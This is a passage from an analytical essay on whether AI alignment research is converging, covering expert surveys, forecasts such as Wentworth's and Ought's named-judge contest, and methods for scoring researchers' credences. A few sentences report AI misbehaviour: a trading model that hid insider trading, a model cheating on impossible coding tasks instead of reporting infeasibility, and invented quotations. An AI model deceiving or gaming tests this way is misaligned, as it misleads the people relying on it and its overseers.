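| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 2.63 | 12 |
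| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 3.38 | 2.55 | 8 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 2.95 | 7 |

The top area ranks first based on ratings from only three experts. If a fourth had rated its importance as 3, its average would have dropped to 4.5 and it would have tied for fourth.

Experts disagreed about the importance of feature and circuit analysis, the search for meaningful units inside a network and the connections between them. Its average rating was moderate, but nobody chose the middle of the scale. Ratings are whole numbers, so only two sets of seven ratings fit the average and variance: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 or 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. By the same reasoning, the eight ratings for validating interpretability methods must have been four 5s, three 4s and a 3.

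Everyone who rated these areas had said they knew the subject. They agreed that checking interpretability methods was important, but were split over one of the methods' main uses. So specialists already disagreed about the older programme months before Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering.

Decision theory and rational agency came 53rd, and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th. The definition of tractability puts such work at a disadvantage, because a theory may need more than two years to produce anything measurable. But the importance question had no time limit, and experts rated both areas as less important than debate, which came 32nd.

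Since experts rated only areas they knew, the ranking partly reflects how enthusiastic each group is about its own area. If people who study debate are more hopeful about their subject than theorists are about theirs, debate will rank higher even if both groups would rank the two areas the same way when comparing them directly. Of the 53 experts, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions, so nearly all of them thought useful work was possible, though not necessarily in the same areas.

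### What researchers expected of one another in 2024

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports an older survey, from 2024, which asked roughly 125 alignment researchers about the field as a whole. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on two discussion sites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years, although 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

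Respondents said how far they agreed with statements of the form "I think X", and later responded to versions that began "I think the community believes X". They generally did not think alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations and least about theory.

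AE Studio thought the doubts about coverage supported its earlier case for neglected approaches. It suspected that researchers preferred interpretability and evaluations because progress there is more direct, measurable and prestigious.

As a group, respondents predicted the popularity of each research direction accurately, but they were less accurate about their colleagues' other views. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also thought colleagues saw advancing AI capabilities as incompatible with alignment research, when most did not, and underestimated how hopeful colleagues were about making significant progress before AGI.

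Organisers can score researchers' predictions of their colleagues' views against the actual answers, but a good score doesn't show that the researchers agree. Suppose half of a field rates agent foundations as very promising (+2) and half as very unpromising (−2). If everyone predicts an average of 0, every prediction is correct even though the field is split between opposite views. The AGI question had the opposite result, with most people sharing a view that they thought was unusual.

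Individual respondents may also have been less accurate than the group. AE Studio compared the total of everyone's predictions with the total of their own ratings. If half the respondents guessed a point too high and half a point too low, the errors would cancel and the group would look perfectly informed.

### Public changes of mind

Some researchers have become more optimistic in public. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job in December 2025, explained why in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*. He argued that AI systems are already learning to follow their developers' intentions and that more training has mostly made them better at it. In one experiment, a model acting as a trader bought shares on inside information and hid it. System prompts that strongly discouraged this behavior reduced its rate to almost 0%, so he concluded that the model had been trying to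 please its employer and had misjudged what was wanted. He also noted that nobody had seen models plot in their written reasoning to take over the world. He described himself as fairly but not completely convinced.

Commenters disputed his reading of the evidence. One cited a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even when the prompt asked it to report that a task was infeasible. Another said he had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and received invented ones that were just what he wanted, which he considered close to lying. A third thought this was ordinary hallucination, since a made-up quotation will look like the one the user asked for. The second and third commenters disagreed about the same transcript, so more transcripts of that kind might not resolve their disagreement.

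David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made a larger numerical change. According to Transformer, in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Using the midpoints of those ranges, the odds fell by a factor of about twelve. He found current models more aligned than he had expected and was optimistic about using AI systems to oversee others.

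Estimates from people who remain worried are hard to compare with these cases because they often concern different outcomes or assume different conditions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only if countries had the political will to coordinate and the world invested heavily in safety.

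A few well-known cases can't show a trend, because people who change their minds dramatically are more likely to write about it, and journalists are more likely to quote them. Suppose that in a field of 500 people, 20 become much more optimistic and 20 become much more pessimistic. If half of the new optimists announce the change but only a tenth of the new pessimists do, perhaps because pessimism is less surprising in this field, the public will hear about ten new optimists and two new pessimists, but not about the 460 people who didn't change their minds. The average opinion may not have moved.

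Changes of mind can also affect who is left to survey. If optimists leave the field because they think the problem is nearly solved, the remaining researchers will look more pessimistic and united.

### The missing repeat survey

No published survey seems to have asked the same alignment researchers the same questions over several years. CaML ran two rounds in 2026, but they used different statements. AE Studio's respondents and the experts surveyed a year later both favoured evaluations over theory. This is only weak evidence that opinion is stable, because the two samples answered different questions and AE Studio's was much younger and less experienced.

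The closest thing to a repeat survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a different population. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists estimated how much AI will have affected society by 2040. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

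Among the 264 experts and forecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the forecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17, and alignment lacks this kind of measurement. Some individual estimates changed more than the averages did, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one point and 11% lowering theirs by as much. Two averages can move closer while individuals in each group move further apart, so a full test would also compare the spread of answers. In the next round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the risk of catastrophe, but the published highlights don't cover which alignment methods they expect to work.

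*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) shows why it matters to survey the same people each time. It compared machine learning researchers' answers from 2016 and 2019 about when machines would have a 50% chance of matching or outdoing people at nearly all work. Separate samples gave almost the same date, 2058 in 2016 and 2060 in 2019. But among 49 people who answered in both years, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift could be due to chance. The apparent stability between the separate samples is also uncertain, because they answered slightly different questions.

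Small changes in the wording of a survey question can have large effects on the answers. Some respondents in 2019 gave the years by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, while others gave its probability by certain years. The first group's timelines were 57% shorter. If one alignment survey used the first format and the next used the second, the results could suggest a sudden change of opinion that never happened.

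Growth is an even bigger problem for alignment, because newcomers can make a field look more united without persuading anyone. As an invented example, suppose that 50 theorists each give today's methods a 10% chance of working and 50 experimenters each give them a 50% chance. The standard deviation is 20 percentage points. Two years later, 400 more experimenters have joined and everyone in their group still says 50%, while the theorists still say 10%. The standard deviation is now

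40 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 12 percentage points

Repeated samples of the whole field would show that researchers' answers had become more alike on average, but not whether they had come to agree or one camp had outgrown the other. To tell these apart, a survey would have to follow the same people, including those who leave the field, and add a fresh sample of newcomers each time.

Outsiders can't easily build such a survey from the existing ones. AE Studio released its data without names, and O'Brien and colleagues collected theirs anonymously. CaML knows who its 14 panellists are and could give them the same statements again in 2027, but about half of them work mainly on other subjects, so their answers would be weak evidence of what alignment researchers think.

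## What forecasts of convergence have been made, and could they be checked?

The best-documented forecast of convergence in alignment research comes from *The Plan*, a set of questions and answers about John Wentworth's research priorities, written in December 2021. He expected the field to go through a "phase transition" within about five years, or by around December 2026. He wrote that researchers did not yet know which questions to ask or what tools would answer them. By the end of the transition, he expected them to have "a general roadmap and toolset" and the field to be "basically-paradigmatic".

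Wentworth wrote that researchers in a confused field don't know which questions matter most, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore, or how to split the problem into parts. Engineers who put satellites into orbit know all of this and are confident that their answers will hold for the next mission. Alignment researchers had answers too, but Wentworth thought most would fail on new kinds of system. An approximation that works for one class of neural networks might not work for later networks, let alone for a bacterium.

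He estimated five years by eyeballing the rate of progress and adding a gut feeling about how close the right concepts were. He described two routes. In one, researchers would learn to extract the natural concepts from a network or a simulation, which would do for alignment what the thermometer did for the study of heat. In the other, they would prove theorems about the structures that evolution and training tend to produce, such as separate modules. He did not expect others to find either route plausible yet.

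Wentworth gave no probability for the transition, although he called it a "crucial load-bearing part" of his reasoning. He thought his plan had a better than even chance of working before AGI arrived, which he expected in 10 to 15 years. At the very least, he expected to have a workable paradigm himself, though whether anyone else "jumps on board" was a more open question. That weaker claim could come true without the field converging.

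### The 40% forecast

A year later Wentworth was more optimistic. He wrote that by early 2022 he and two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had arrived from different directions at roughly the same problem of how the concepts in one mind correspond to those in another and to things in the world. He thought interpretability researchers were approaching it through experiments.

He therefore gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would "converge toward primarily working on decoding the internal language of neural nets". This work would then solidify into a paradigm, with interpretability as its experimental branch and theory to guide what kinds of structure researchers look for. He also expected people to lose interest in convoluted training schemes and to talk more about reading and writing a network's concepts directly. He meant decoding that includes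 mathematical structure, and considered it nearly useless to translate a network's contents into ordinary language without it.

Wentworth judged that his own research was on schedule or slightly ahead, but he had missed one practical milestone. In *The Plan*, he had hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions in the first half of 2022. By the end of that year, attempts on the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, had basically failed, although a more limited version had worked on a small image network.

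### How Wentworth changed his mind

*The Plan − 2023 Version*, which Wentworth published on 30 December 2023, about halfway through the two-year window, does not return to his 40% forecast. In it, he complained that interpretability researchers treated neurons, or directions in a network's activity, as the natural units of meaning because these were easy to measure. He compared this to modelling a network as a decision tree, finding that the tree has to be enormous, and concluding that the network is hopelessly complex when the fault is the choice of a tree. If he was right, the experimenters had not yet taken up the theorists' question.

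In December 2024, he declared the hope of a paradigm "basically dead" in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He conceded "some degree of paradigm formation", but thought it had happened around easy problems. He explained why with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on an easier problem and gets results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. As this repeats, he argued, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter.

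One reviewer replied that much of this is just sensible prioritisation of problems that people can make progress on. The reviewer also said Wentworth had got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of people on MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Another reviewer found the account of Alice and Bob insightful but thought people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

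At the end of that month Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome at "definitely below 50%" and said that he and his collaborator would have to do more of the work themselves. Giving up the forecast had changed both his expectations and his plans.

John Wentworth's next annual update contained no forecast about the field. He described one "foothold", the mathematics of what information a good summary must contain, and said the main task was to find the next one. A commenter replied that he did not seem to be making much progress compared with how close he had said he was.

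### Did the field turn to decoding networks?

The 40% forecast had a deadline of December 2024 at the latest, so it should be possible to settle, but this is difficult because Wentworth did not define "the field" or "primarily".

Conference papers are one way to measure the field, and by that measure interpretability very probably did not make up a majority of safety research in 2024. Silva and Oduro put 779 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 in their group for interpretability and understanding. About 19 of these were from 2020 and 417 from 2025. The other 343 were 40% of the 866 safety papers from 2021 to 2024. A majority of the 580 safety papers in 2024 would have been at least 291, which would leave at most 52 interpretability papers among the 286 safety papers from 2021 to 2023, or 18%. A share that low is very unlikely, since the share was 56% in 2020 and 32.5% in 2025. If the share in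 2021 to 2023 was between those two figures, the share in 2024 was between 32% and 43%.

| Reading of the forecast | Evidence | Did it come true? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of conference papers in 2024 | Probably 32% to 43% | No |
| A rising share of conference papers | 56% in 2020, about 40% in 2021–24, 32.5% in 2025 | No |
| The largest group of conference papers in 2024 | The largest group over the six years as a whole | Probably, but it probably was in 2022 as well |
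| More researchers than any other line of work | In late 2025, 100 to 200 full-time equivalents on reverse engineering and over 500 on routine alignment training | No, unless company training teams are left out |
| Most of AI companies' safety effort | No published breakdown of staff; plans rely heavily on training, oversight and testing | Probably not |
| The most respected line of work | Favourable opinions from researchers | Probably |

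The last reading has some support. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls mechanistic interpretability "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field", and respondents to AE Studio's 2024 survey were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations. But Wentworth's forecast was about what people would work on, which can differ from what they respect.

The fairest verdict is that the forecast did not come true. It would count as true only under two readings that require little or no change in what researchers do, whereas Wentworth was predicting a shift. He had given a 60% chance that the forecast would not come true, so the result does not reflect badly on him, and a single forecast is weak evidence of anyone's judgement.

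In December 2026, two years after the forecast's deadline, Anthropic's interpretability team said that its most promising tools translate a model's internal activity into text. This could be called decoding the internal language of neural networks, which fits the forecast's wording, but it took the form that Wentworth had dismissed. Researchers also did not lose interest in elaborate training schemes, as Anthropic's use of a constitution to train Claude shows.

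### Did the field become paradigmatic?

The five-year forecast is harder to settle because it doesn't specify a measure. A supporter could point out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI train, monitor and test their models in similar ways, and call this a roadmap and a toolset. Taken literally, the forecast could be correct even if the roadmap were a bad one.

The forecast has failed by Wentworth's own standard, though. He wanted answers that researchers could trust on new kinds of system, as satellite engineers trust theirs. The field has not settled what it can safely ignore. OpenAI's chief scientist says there is no satisfactory theory of how training generalises. Interpretability researchers disagree about the basic unit of explanation, and specialists who rated the search for features and circuits were split, with some calling it very important and others unimportant.

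The weaker claim, that Wentworth would have a workable paradigm of his own, also looks false. A year before the deadline, he described half of his problem as wide open, namely how structure in the world ends up inside a trained network. He usually reports his progress around the end of December, so he may soon assess the fifth year himself.

"About five years" is an imprecise date too, and a supporter could reasonably ask for another year. Wentworth wrote the post to explain his plans, so it is no surprise that he left these details out. Still, one more sentence in 2022 would have made the 40% forecast checkable. For example, he could have predicted that more than half of the safety papers at named conferences in 2024 would be about the inside of neural networks.

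### Ought's experiment with a named judge

Forecasters can handle a vague question by agreeing in advance on a person who will answer it. Ought, an organisation that builds tools for reasoning, did this in its 2020 contest, *Competition*. The question was when a majority of AGI researchers, a wider population than alignment researchers, would agree with safety concerns. The judge was Rohin Shah, who was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and now leads an alignment team at Google DeepMind.

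Shah began by turning the question into an imaginary survey. Every year he would talk to 2,000 top AI researchers, made up of the 1,000 best paid in industry and the 1,000 most cited in universities. After each conversation he would record whether

1. the person's work was related to AGI,
2. they broadly understood the safety community's main concerns, and
3. they agreed that at least one of these concerns was unsolved and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until someone had solved it.

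He would then calculate

share who agree = people with three yeses / people with a yes to the first question

The contest's question was in what year this share would first reach 50%. If it never did, the answer counted as "after 2100", so the possible answers covered every outcome.

Shah also said what he would count as understanding in 2020. A researcher had to know about reward gaming, where an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. They also had to know why systems with very different goals might take the same steps, such as acquiring resources, and why human values are hard to learn. He left out inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goals its training was meant to give it, because the safety community had not converged on its importance. This standard could therefore change as the community's views changed.

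Shah spent half an hour on a first estimate. He expected AI with roughly human-level reasoning in about 20 years, with some alarming incidents a few years earlier. He thought agreement would spread within one to ten years of the first incident. He gave a 25% chance that agreement would never come and a 10% chance that it would come after 2100. The remaining 65% was for agreement this century, including about 35 percentage points for the next 20 years. He gave a 0.1% chance that a majority already agreed.

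Other people then tried to predict what Shah would think after reading their arguments. They drew their predictions in Elicit, software that Ought (2020) had built for making probability distributions and tracking how beliefs change. They posted the predictions and their reasoning in a public thread. One $200 prize went to the distribution closest to Shah's final one. For the other, Shah scored each comment from 0 to 5 by how much it had changed his mind, and Ought drew a winner at random, giving higher-scored comments a better chance.

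Shah raised his probability that a majority already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and conceded in the discussion that 0.1% had been far too confident. He also raised his probability for "after 2100 or never" from 35% to 40%. Ethan Perez won the prize for accuracy. He expected Shah not to change his mind much, so he took Shah's first distribution, multiplied the probability for the next two years by four, and adjusted every other period by 20% or less.

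The comments show how much the answer depended on the wording. Jacob Pfau, whose comment won the other prize, looked at the 20 most cited AI researchers and guessed that 7 of the 9 who might qualify would agree with the third statement. He then realised that he had misread the formula and divided by the number of people who understood the concerns, instead of the number whose work was related to AGI. With the right denominator, his estimate for the present fell to between a quarter and a third. Perez pointed out that the result also depended on which work counts as related to AGI. Concern about safety was common among reinforcement learning researchers, but he recognised only one probable sympathiser among the 100 most cited language processing researchers.

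Another commenter asked what "build superintelligent AGI" meant. If it covered any theoretical work that might help, he said, almost nobody would agree to stop. If it meant finishing the training of a working system, he hoped that well over half already agreed. Shah replied that he meant something like the second.

The contest produced a clear result within weeks, on a question that might otherwise have stayed open for decades. But the forecasters were predicting Shah's opinion, so if he was wrong and didn't change his mind, his wrong answer would still have counted as correct. Nobody can check his dates directly either, because the interviews were imaginary.

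Ought envisioned a wider use in which Shah might study the arguments in depth for one question in ten, and for the other nine skim them and adopt the forecasters' prediction as his own view. If forecasters did not know which questions he would study, they would have a reason to take all of them seriously. *Part 2* of a series on research and forecasting describes an earlier experiment that applied the same idea to a history book. A researcher picked ten claims from the book and spent three minutes on a first estimate for each. Forecasters then predicted how credible she would find the claims after ten more hours of research.

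### Four questions that someone could settle

A checkable question about convergence needs a data source, a threshold, a date and an adjudicator. It also needs a rule for handling changes in the categories, because a field that is still forming will probably rename its parts before that date. Here is one question for each sense of convergence and one for the companies' plans.

| Sense | Question | Data | Answer due |
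|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Will the effective number of topics in 2028 be at least a quarter lower than in 2025? | Safety papers at the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro covered, in their seven groups | 30 June 2029 |
| Methods | Will at least 20% of the 2028 safety papers on subjects other than interpretability analyse the inside of a model? | The same papers, with Silva and Oduro's labels for methods | 30 June 2029 |
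| Beliefs | Will the standard deviation of a fixed panel's answers fall by at least 20% between 2027 and 2029? | A new survey of at least 200 alignment researchers | 31 December 2029 |
| Company plans | Will Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI name the same main safeguard for models whose written reasoning reveals little? | The latest plan that each company has published by the end of 2028 | 31 March 2029 |

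For the first question, the adjudicator could be a specialist in publication statistics who has no stake in any alignment agenda and is named before anyone makes a forecast. The adjudicator would first calculate the exact figure for 2025, which is between 3.1 and 4.4 according to Silva and Oduro's totals. If it is 4, the threshold would be 3. If one group then had half of the papers in 2028, two had a fifth each and another had a tenth, the figure for 2028 would be 2.9 and the answer would be yes. Silva and Oduro used a classifier with downloadable weights, so the adjudicator can run the same model with the same instructions in 2029. If a conference is not held in one of the two years, as happened with the language conference NAACL in 2023, the adjudicator would exclude its papers from both years.

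Papers that fit none of the seven groups would go into an eighth. If this group held more than 10% of the papers in either year, the adjudicator would have someone else draw up a new list of topics, sort the papers from both years again, and answer yes only if the number of topics had fallen far enough under both lists. The new list is needed because a group that large might contain one dominant new subject, which would pass this test, or twenty small ones, which would probably fail it.

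The definition of a safety paper would also have to stay fixed. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had filed under explainability, Silva and Oduro classified only 19% as safety and 44.5% as reliability. If researchers came to count all work on explaining models as interpretability, the interpretability group would grow even if nobody changed what they studied.

The question about methods tests whether interpretability is becoming a tool for the whole field. If all interpretability papers analyse the inside of a model, Silva and Oduro's totals imply that about 4% of other safety papers do too. If only nine tenths of interpretability papers do, the figure for other safety papers is about 10%. In either case, a result of 20% would be at least a doubling. The same adjudicator could settle this question, but would need to check a sample of perhaps 200 papers by hand, because Silva and Oduro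 did not report how well their labels for methods agreed with a second model's. A paper using a new technique would count if the technique takes a model's internal activity as input, whatever it is called, so tools that translate this activity into text would qualify, but tools that use only the model's answers would not.

No existing survey can supply the data on beliefs. An organisation with experience of repeat panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute, could run a panel and adjudicate. Members would estimate the probability that a statement like this is true: "The methods on the attached list, improved but without a fundamentally new idea, will be enough to keep AI systems that outperform the best human researchers from deliberately working against their developers." The list would describe the methods in use in 2027 and not change afterwards.

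The panel has to be large because a measured spread varies by chance. If the answers are roughly bell-shaped and the two rounds are treated as independent, chance alone would typically change the standard deviation between rounds by about 7% with 200 people and about 14% with 50. A 20% fall would therefore be fairly convincing with 200 people but weak evidence with 50. The comparison would include only people who answered both times, and anyone who had left the field would stay on the panel. The organisers would cancel the question if fewer than 70% replied in the second round, or if more than a fifth said the statement no longer made sense.

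The fourth question starts from the companies' different fallback plans. Anthropic's is better tools for reading internal activity, Google DeepMind's is AI control, and OpenAI's is models that are easier to monitor. Three outside adjudicators would separately read the latest plans and choose each company's main safeguard from these three options or "other". The answer would be yes if at least two adjudicators chose the same safeguard for all three companies. Two plans marked "other" would match only if the adjudicators had described the same technique in writing before comparing notes. If a company stopped publishing plans, the answer would be no, because a missing plan is not evidence of agreement. If a company merged with another, the successor's plan would count.

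### Easy questions and important ones

The first of these questions is easy to settle, but its answer could be almost irrelevant to convergence, because the number of topics would fall if funders stopped paying for two of them or a conference changed its rules. Shah's imaginary survey would measure what he cared about, which is whether people understand a problem and accept what follows from it, but it would take 2,000 interviews a year and a great deal of judgement. Wentworth's phrase "basically-paradigmatic" captures even more of what people want to know, but five years later they can still argue about whether it applies.

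Making a question precise usually means measuring a proxy for what people care about, and the proxy can change when the thing itself does not. This is especially likely with company plans, because a company can rewrite a document without reassigning any staff.

Several imperfect questions together can do better than one, provided that they fail for different reasons. As an invented example, suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that the field is really converging. Suppose also that each question has a 70% chance of a yes if it is and a 30% chance if it isn't. Then

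new odds = old odds × (0.7 / 0.3)^(number of yeses − number of noes)

One yes raises the reader's probability from 20% to 37%. Four yeses raise it to 88%, while three yeses and one no raise it to 58%.

These figures assume that errors in the answers to the four questions are independent. Errors on the topics and methods questions would not be, because both questions use the same papers, classifier and definition of safety. If those two questions always gave the same answer, they would count as one, and four yeses would raise the probability to 76% instead of 88%. The survey and the company plans therefore add more information than another count of papers would, even though they cost more.

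A mixed result would also be informative. If topics and methods converged but the panel's answers stayed as far apart as before, alignment would resemble quantum mechanics, where physicists use the same calculations but disagree about what they mean. If beliefs converged while topics spread out, researchers might have agreed on the problem and divided up the work. A single question about "convergence" would not distinguish these outcomes. Forecasters should give a probability for each question separately, and the organisers should announce before the first forecast how they will combine the answers, for example by requiring at least three yeses, including one on beliefs. Otherwise someone could wait for the results and then define convergence by the favourable ones.

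Ought's method could cover part of what the indicators miss. A panel of judges with different views of alignment could spend several days in 2029 deciding whether the field has a shared paradigm, and publish their reasons. Forecasters would predict the panel's verdict as well as the answers to the four narrower questions. If the judges found a shared paradigm but most of the indicators did not point to one, the judges' reasons would show what the next set of questions could measure.

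## How can researchers' credences be elicited and scored?

Forecasts of convergence are useful only if the forecasters report what they think and someone can check their answers later. The closest working model is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has collected forecasts about AI every month since June 2025. A panel on alignment research could copy much of its design, but alignment researchers are fewer, know one another better and have more at stake in the answers.

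### Choosing the panel

LEAP's organisers wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they invited highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Of those invited, 339 completed at least one of the first three surveys (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the original invitation list, and only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. The organisers corrected for these differences by weighting the answers. If a group supplies 28% of the answers but should supply 14%, each member's answers get a weight of 0.5 and everyone else's get about 1.2. After weighting for several characteristics at once, the share with ties to effective altruism was 12% and the share at leading labs was 16%. The overall results barely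 changed.

Organisers could weight an alignment panel's answers by research agenda, employer and experience. But weighting assumes that the people in each group who answer resemble those who don't. If only three members of companies' training teams reply, their opinions will stand in for those of hundreds. The organisers should publish each group's target share before they see any answers, so that nobody can choose weights to suit a result.

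### How wording changes the answers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times about when machines will outperform people at every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part, 15% of those invited. As in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, some respondents gave years and others gave probabilities. The 50% point was 17 years away for those who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities, although both formats ask for points on the same curve and so should produce the same result.

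*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same kind of gap in all the prediction questions of the 2016 survey. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so both surveys averaged the results from the two.

Changing the description of the event made an even bigger difference. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 when the question was about all "tasks" and 2116 when it was about all "occupations". The gap surprised Grace and colleagues because an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks. Respondents had thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they answered the question about occupations, and this may have made full automation seem further away.

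The question format can also affect whether opinion seems to have changed. Among the 49 researchers whom Zhang and colleagues followed from 2016 to 2019, those who gave probabilities showed a statistically significant shift towards later dates (p = 0.03), but those who gave years showed no sign of a shift (p = 0.86). A panel on convergence should therefore randomly assign each person to one of the two formats and use the same format for that person every time.

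One LEAP question asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the original report wrongly presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, the organisers corrected the report and the announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

The two numbers can differ a lot. Take a panellist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 10% to call progress rapid even if it isn't. The share she should expect is

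0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would give almost the same answer. This confusion would also arise if organisers asked what share of alignment researchers will say in 2029 that their field has a paradigm.

A later LEAP question avoided this by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This answer is a probability, but it still depends partly on how panellists expect their colleagues to judge the evidence.

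### Collecting more than a best guess

For most numerical questions, LEAP's panellists give three figures. They think the true value has a 25% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 75% chance of being below the third. The wider the gaps, the less certain the panellist. This makes it possible to separate uncertainty from disagreement:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

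Murphy and colleagues found that the two parts were almost equal across the panel's questions, at 49% and 51%.

Measuring convergence requires separating disagreement between researchers from the uncertainty within each researcher's forecast. Suppose two researchers forecast interpretability's share of safety papers in 2028. One expects 20% and the other 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance within their forecasts is 100 and the variance between them is also 100, for a total of 200. A year later both expect 30%, but each now has a standard deviation of about 14 points. The total is still about 200, but all of it is now within their forecasts. A survey that collected only best guesses would show that the researchers now agree, but not that both had become less certain.

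A narrow margin of error around an average forecast doesn't show that the forecasters agree. Grace and colleagues point out that the margin around their average forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people responded, not because the respondents' predictions had converged.

### Exchanging reasons and answering again

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether discussion makes forecasters' predictions converge. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it lasted four months and had 169 participants. There were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of very accurate predictions. Over four stages, participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*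 says the two groups should have been able to converge on good predictions but didn't.

A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the two groups worked together to find "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

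Alignment optimists and pessimists could do the same. For example, a researcher might give today's methods a 30% chance of being enough for much more capable systems. She thinks there is a one in three chance that a certain training method will still work on the models of 2030. If it does, her 30% would rise to 50%, and if it doesn't, it would fall to 20%. Her expected change of mind is

1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × 10 ≈ 13 percentage points

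A question that would move a researcher from 30% only to 31% or 29% is hardly worth asking. The best cruxes would also bring the two sides of a disagreement closer together, whatever the answer.

Panellists should answer privately, read one another's reasons without names attached, and then answer again. The organisers should keep both answers. If panellists argue with one another every year, they may converge even though the rest of the field does not. To account for this, the organisers could let a random half of the panel exchange reasons while the other half only answers. The second half's answers would measure opinion in the field, and the difference between the halves would show how much the discussion had changed people's minds. Each half would be smaller than the full panel, so its results would be less precise.

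### Combining the answers

LEAP usually reports the median, which a few extreme answers can't move much. It uses averages when panellists divide 100% among several scenarios, because medians, unlike averages, might not add up to 100%.

In the 2022 tournament, combining forecasts helped more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance.

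Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast may have beaten the first rule slightly but did not beat the second. Organisers of a convergence panel should publish both rules' predictions alongside the panel's. If researchers can't predict the 2028 mix of topics better than a straight line through earlier years does, their forecasts add little on that question.

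Organisers could also give more weight to people who have forecast well before. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu cite growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait. But most alignment researchers have no forecasting record. Whatever method organisers use, they should publish the full spread of answers alongside the average, since an average can hide a split.

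### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, then

Brier penalty = (p − x)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. John Wentworth's 40% forecast that the field would converge on decoding neural networks did not come true, so its penalty is 0.4², or 0.16. A forecast of 50% would have had a penalty of 0.25.

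To see why this rewards honesty, let q be the forecaster's real credence. There is a chance q, as she sees it, that her penalty will be (1 − p)², and a chance 1 − q that it will be p². Her expected penalty is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Her report doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second is zero if she reports her real credence and positive otherwise.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between p and x, someone with a credence of 40% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 40% and only 0.40 for saying 0%. The rule would push everyone towards reporting 0% or 100%.

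The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The expected penalty is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope, (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, is zero only when p equals q.

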